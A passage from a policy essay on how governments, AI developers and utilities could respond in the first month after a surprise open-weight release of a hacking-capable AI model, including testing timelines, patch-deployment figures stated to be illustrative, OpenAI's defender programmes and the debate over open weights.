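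Gold Eagle, the White House's vulnerability clearinghouse, is the government's most concrete addition to this list. After a strong model comes out, hundreds of people may report the same flaw, many reports will be wrong, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't sort through them all. A clearinghouse can remove duplicates and put the worst flaws first. Someone still has to write the fixes, and that was the slowest part of Project Glasswing.

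Planners also need scenarios that events could disprove. In the Belfer Center's October 2026 pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism, researchers imagined that a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack had already happened and asked which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. The study describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking rewards imagination over evidence, because planners can drop a scenario if its predictions fail. The study also draws attention to distributors, such as the sites that host model weights, which most plans for government action leave out.

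### A release on a Friday

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a new model's weights on a Friday evening, Washington time, without warning. The model is as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the Zero Energy test network. The example is invented, but the timing is realistic because GLM-5.2 came out on a Saturday.

On the first day, hosting sites such as Hugging Face would have to decide whether to carry the file. Refusing would deter some casual users, but others would already have copies. CAISI and its British counterpart could download the weights and start testing if they had enough free chips and staff willing to work the weekend. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, a test like Zero Energy that began at nine on Saturday morning would finish before dawn on Monday. The NSA could run its own classified tests. CISA could warn power and water companies, though at first it would have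 little to tell them beyond the developer's claims.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably help sooner than the government, because they have closed models of similar or greater ability and know what those can do. They could open their programmes for defenders to more organisations that night, but the decision would be theirs, since no published rule requires it. The review under Executive Order 14409 covers closed models whose developers submit them, so officials might have to spend part of the weekend working out who is in charge after a foreign open release.

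**The first week.** By about Wednesday the testers should know whether the model is as dangerous as it looks. CAISI has shown it can work this fast. The former State Department official writing in Just Security saw it test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after it came out. Getting permission to publish therefore seems to cause more delay than testing, and a plan could grant that permission in advance. The same official estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation at CAISI, including regular tests of Chinese models.

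Software companies would meanwhile be using the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their products. Getting fixes to users quickly would matter more than usual, because GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack. A company that publishes a fix on Tuesday and updates its users the following Monday gives attackers six days to build and use an attack. Companies could agree beforehand to shorten that delay in an emergency.

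Politicians would probably also demand a ban on the new model. Preparing the ban would occupy some of the same officials, and the hostile services that already had the weights would still have them.

In the first month, most of the remaining work is getting fixes installed. Suppose 10,000 small hospitals and utilities need an urgent fix, and each installs it after a random delay, as in Commey's model. The table compares average delays of 60 and 15 days. All these figures are made up.

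| Time after the fix is available | Still exposed, 60-day average | Still exposed, 15-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9,800 | 9,400 |
| 1 week | 8,900 | 6,300 |
| 1 month | 6,100 | 1,400 |

Faster installation helps a lot by the end of the month but only a little in the first few days, when operators need other protection. They can disconnect equipment that does not have to be online, watch their networks more closely, check that their backups work, and be ready to run pumps by hand.

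Present arrangements fall furthest short for small organisations, since the executive order provides no new money to help them. OpenAI has started to fill part of the gap. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Daybreak for America programme offers models to local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments with cyber security, trains their staff to use the models. OpenAI is also building its models into the products of more than 35 technology and security companies. This may help small utilities most, because they can use products they already have without learning to run a model.

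After the month ended, CAISI would also need to test the model again in the form attackers were using. By then, other people would have retrained it and built better software around it.

### Where the two camps still differ

Supporters of wide access have little reason to oppose this, since it doesn't take models away from anyone. Worst-case planners get some protection against the models that American rules can't reach. CNAS also argues that AI companies have reason to support it, because an AI disaster could cause a public backlash like the one that held back nuclear power for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

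One disagreement is over who should get defensive tools first. In its April 2026 cyber security plan, OpenAI promises to "democratize" cyber defence. In practice, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI vets defenders and gives stronger models to those it trusts more and whose work requires them. It planned to extend access to government agencies and large cloud and security companies, and to reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries.

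Starting with large companies makes sense because one repair at a cloud provider can protect millions of customers. But small organisations install fixes last and have the fewest staff, and a volunteer who maintains an important piece of software may not fit any of OpenAI's categories. In Seger and colleagues' terms, OpenAI is widening access while keeping governance to itself, since it decides whom to trust. Anyone, including attackers, can use a model with open weights without such approval.

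Money is a second source of disagreement. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical help during what the company calls a "defender's window", the period before attackers catch up. That is a large sum next to the $60 million a year suggested for CAISI, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI's real cost is lower if it counts the subsidy at its normal prices, and some of the organisations it helps will become paying customers.

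In an appeal for collective action, OpenAI also called for governments to fund cyber defence, beginning with essential services that lack staff or money. Taxpayers would pay for part of the damage that new models make possible. Governments could instead charge developers, but a Chinese company that gives away its model weights would not contribute, so its American competitors would bear the whole cost. Public money therefore seems hard to avoid, at least for water services and hospitals.

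The hardest disagreement is over whether better preparation would justify more openness. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, a better-prepared society and new standards could make open models safer. The blog essay *Responsibility follows control* accepts that publishing weights is effectively irreversible, but supports blocking a release only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Under that test, better preparation makes restrictions harder to justify.

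Worst-case planners can reply that a government which relaxes its rules as defences improve may end up no safer. If preparation halves the damage from each attack and wider release doubles the number of attacks, the total damage stays the same. The government might accept that result if the benefits of release are large enough, but it would have to be honest that better defences had not reduced the total damage. In biology, defences may improve too little to offset wider release, since nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight.

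Preparation can also lapse. A city may cancel its security contract in a bad budget year, while the model weights that made the contract necessary remain available. A government that wanted to allow more open releases could reduce this problem by making them depend on measurable results, such as the share of water companies that install an urgent fix within two weeks, and by checking those results again before each new frontier model release.
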